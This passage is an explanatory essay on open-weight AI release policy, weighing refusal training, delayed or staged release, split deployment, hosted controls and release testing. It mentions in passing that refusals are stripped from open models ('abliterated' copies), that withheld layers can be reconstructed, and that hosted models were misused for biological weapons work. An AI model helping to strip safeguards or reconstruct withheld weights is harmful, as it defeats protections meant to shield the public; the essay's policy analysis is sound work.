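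The forum evidence also casts doubt on how much a stripped model helps a novice. Users often asked for free access to chatbots advertised as having no guardrails, but Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence of beginners succeeding with them, and beginners got more use out of ready-made scripts. If that holds more widely, both sides overstate the stakes for ordinary cybercrime, because a refusal often withholds little of value to the person asking.

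Refusal training is probably worth keeping for ordinary users and casual misusers, but it shouldn't count as evidence that a model with dangerous abilities is safe to publish.

### Withholding or delaying the weights

A developer who withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, but publishing can't be undone. This favours waiting when the dangers are uncertain. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives this as one reason open-weight models may carry more risk than closed ones, in a statement reprinted in IT-Online's *Anthropic lays out its position on Open Weights* (2026).

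Waiting to release the weights also prevents outside researchers from studying the model and leaves customers dependent on the provider, which may change or end the service. It achieves little if a competitor soon publishes something equally capable. NPR cites an estimate that open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, so one company's decision to withhold its weights may delay access to that level of capability by only months.

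A delay of a few months helps more in some fields than in others. Security researchers told NPR that companies using closed models to find and repair software flaws may still have an advantage over attackers using open ones. A delay lets the companies repair more flaws before attackers catch up. Amodei worries that biology is different, because a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while defences would take years to build. A few months would add little to the time available for building them.

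### Releasing in stages

A developer can open a model in stages, first giving it to selected testers, then offering it through an API, and publishing the weights only if nothing alarming happens. Casper and colleagues suggest that a fine-tuning API can serve as one of these stages. If the developer deliberately accepts all training data, misusers have little reason to disguise theirs, and the developer can see what people try to do with the model before giving up control of it by publishing the weights.

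A limited trial may still miss the most important attackers, since a patient one can wait for the full release. The trial helps only if the developer is willing to cancel that release when the results are bad.

Another option is split deployment, in which the user runs most of the model and the developer keeps some layers on a server. The developer can then cut off access, but the user's machine has to contact the server for every token. If each exchange takes a twentieth of a second, a 500-token answer takes 25 seconds longer. Attackers may also be able to reconstruct the missing layers, which is already easy for small hidden portions of small models.

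Encryption could in theory let people run a model whose weights they can't read. According to Casper and colleagues, current systems can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, and gpt-oss-120b is more than a thousand times larger.

### Hosted access with controls

A provider that hosts a model keeps the filters, logs and bans it would lose in an open release. Hughes and colleagues add that chatbots give law enforcement a place to look for criminal use. But these controls don't prevent all misuse. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* mentions the September 2026 revelation that people had used Claude, Anthropic's hosted model, in ways that could support biological weapons work.

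Hosting also requires customers to send their data to another company and accept its judgement about which requests are legitimate. An open-weight model may be the better choice for a hospital with confidential records, or for a defender whose urgent work looks like an attack.

### Strengthening society's defences

Narayanan and colleagues argue that society has to prepare for models without safeguards anyway, because earlier releases are already good enough for disinformation and scams. They recommend defending the places attackers would target, such as social media and software code. These defences work whichever model an attacker uses, and even if the attacker uses no AI.

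They are slow and expensive, though, and the costs often fall on people who gained nothing from the model's release. They also can't undo harm that happens as soon as someone creates the content, as with sexual images of real people. Hughes and colleagues call for keeping technical guardrails and also regulating the business models of the large platforms that spread such material.

### When open release is worth the risk

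In July 2026, after reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter in defence of open weights. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others had signed by 24 July (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). OpenAI and Google joined within days, leaving Anthropic as the only major frontier developer not to sign, according to The Indian Express.

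Amodei accepted much of the letter, agreeing that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in some areas and give customers more control. He called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also opposed a ban on business use, because legitimate American companies are rarely the ones likely to misuse a model. He disagreed with the letter's claims that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Neither company is neutral, since Nvidia profits when more people run their own models and Anthropic sells access to hosted ones.

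Open release also has benefits that don't depend on any company's interests. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers do safety research on a model close to the frontier. Weidmann's worry about concentrated power is another argument for openness. Evidence of serious harm from stripped language models is still limited, even though thousands of them have been available for more than a year.

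That record supports releasing models that offer roughly the abilities people already have. It is much less informative about a future model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, because the harm from a single success could outweigh years of benefits. Amodei wants safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. Tech Against Terrorism wants developers not to release any new model that fails a common test.

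The choice of test would largely decide what developers could publish. Tech Against Terrorism's own benchmark would have blocked three in five models in its latest run. No abliterated model passed, so a rule that applied the benchmark to stripped copies might block every open-weight model, including small ones without dangerous knowledge. A release test has to measure the stripped copy's capabilities as well as whether it refuses harmful requests, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss.
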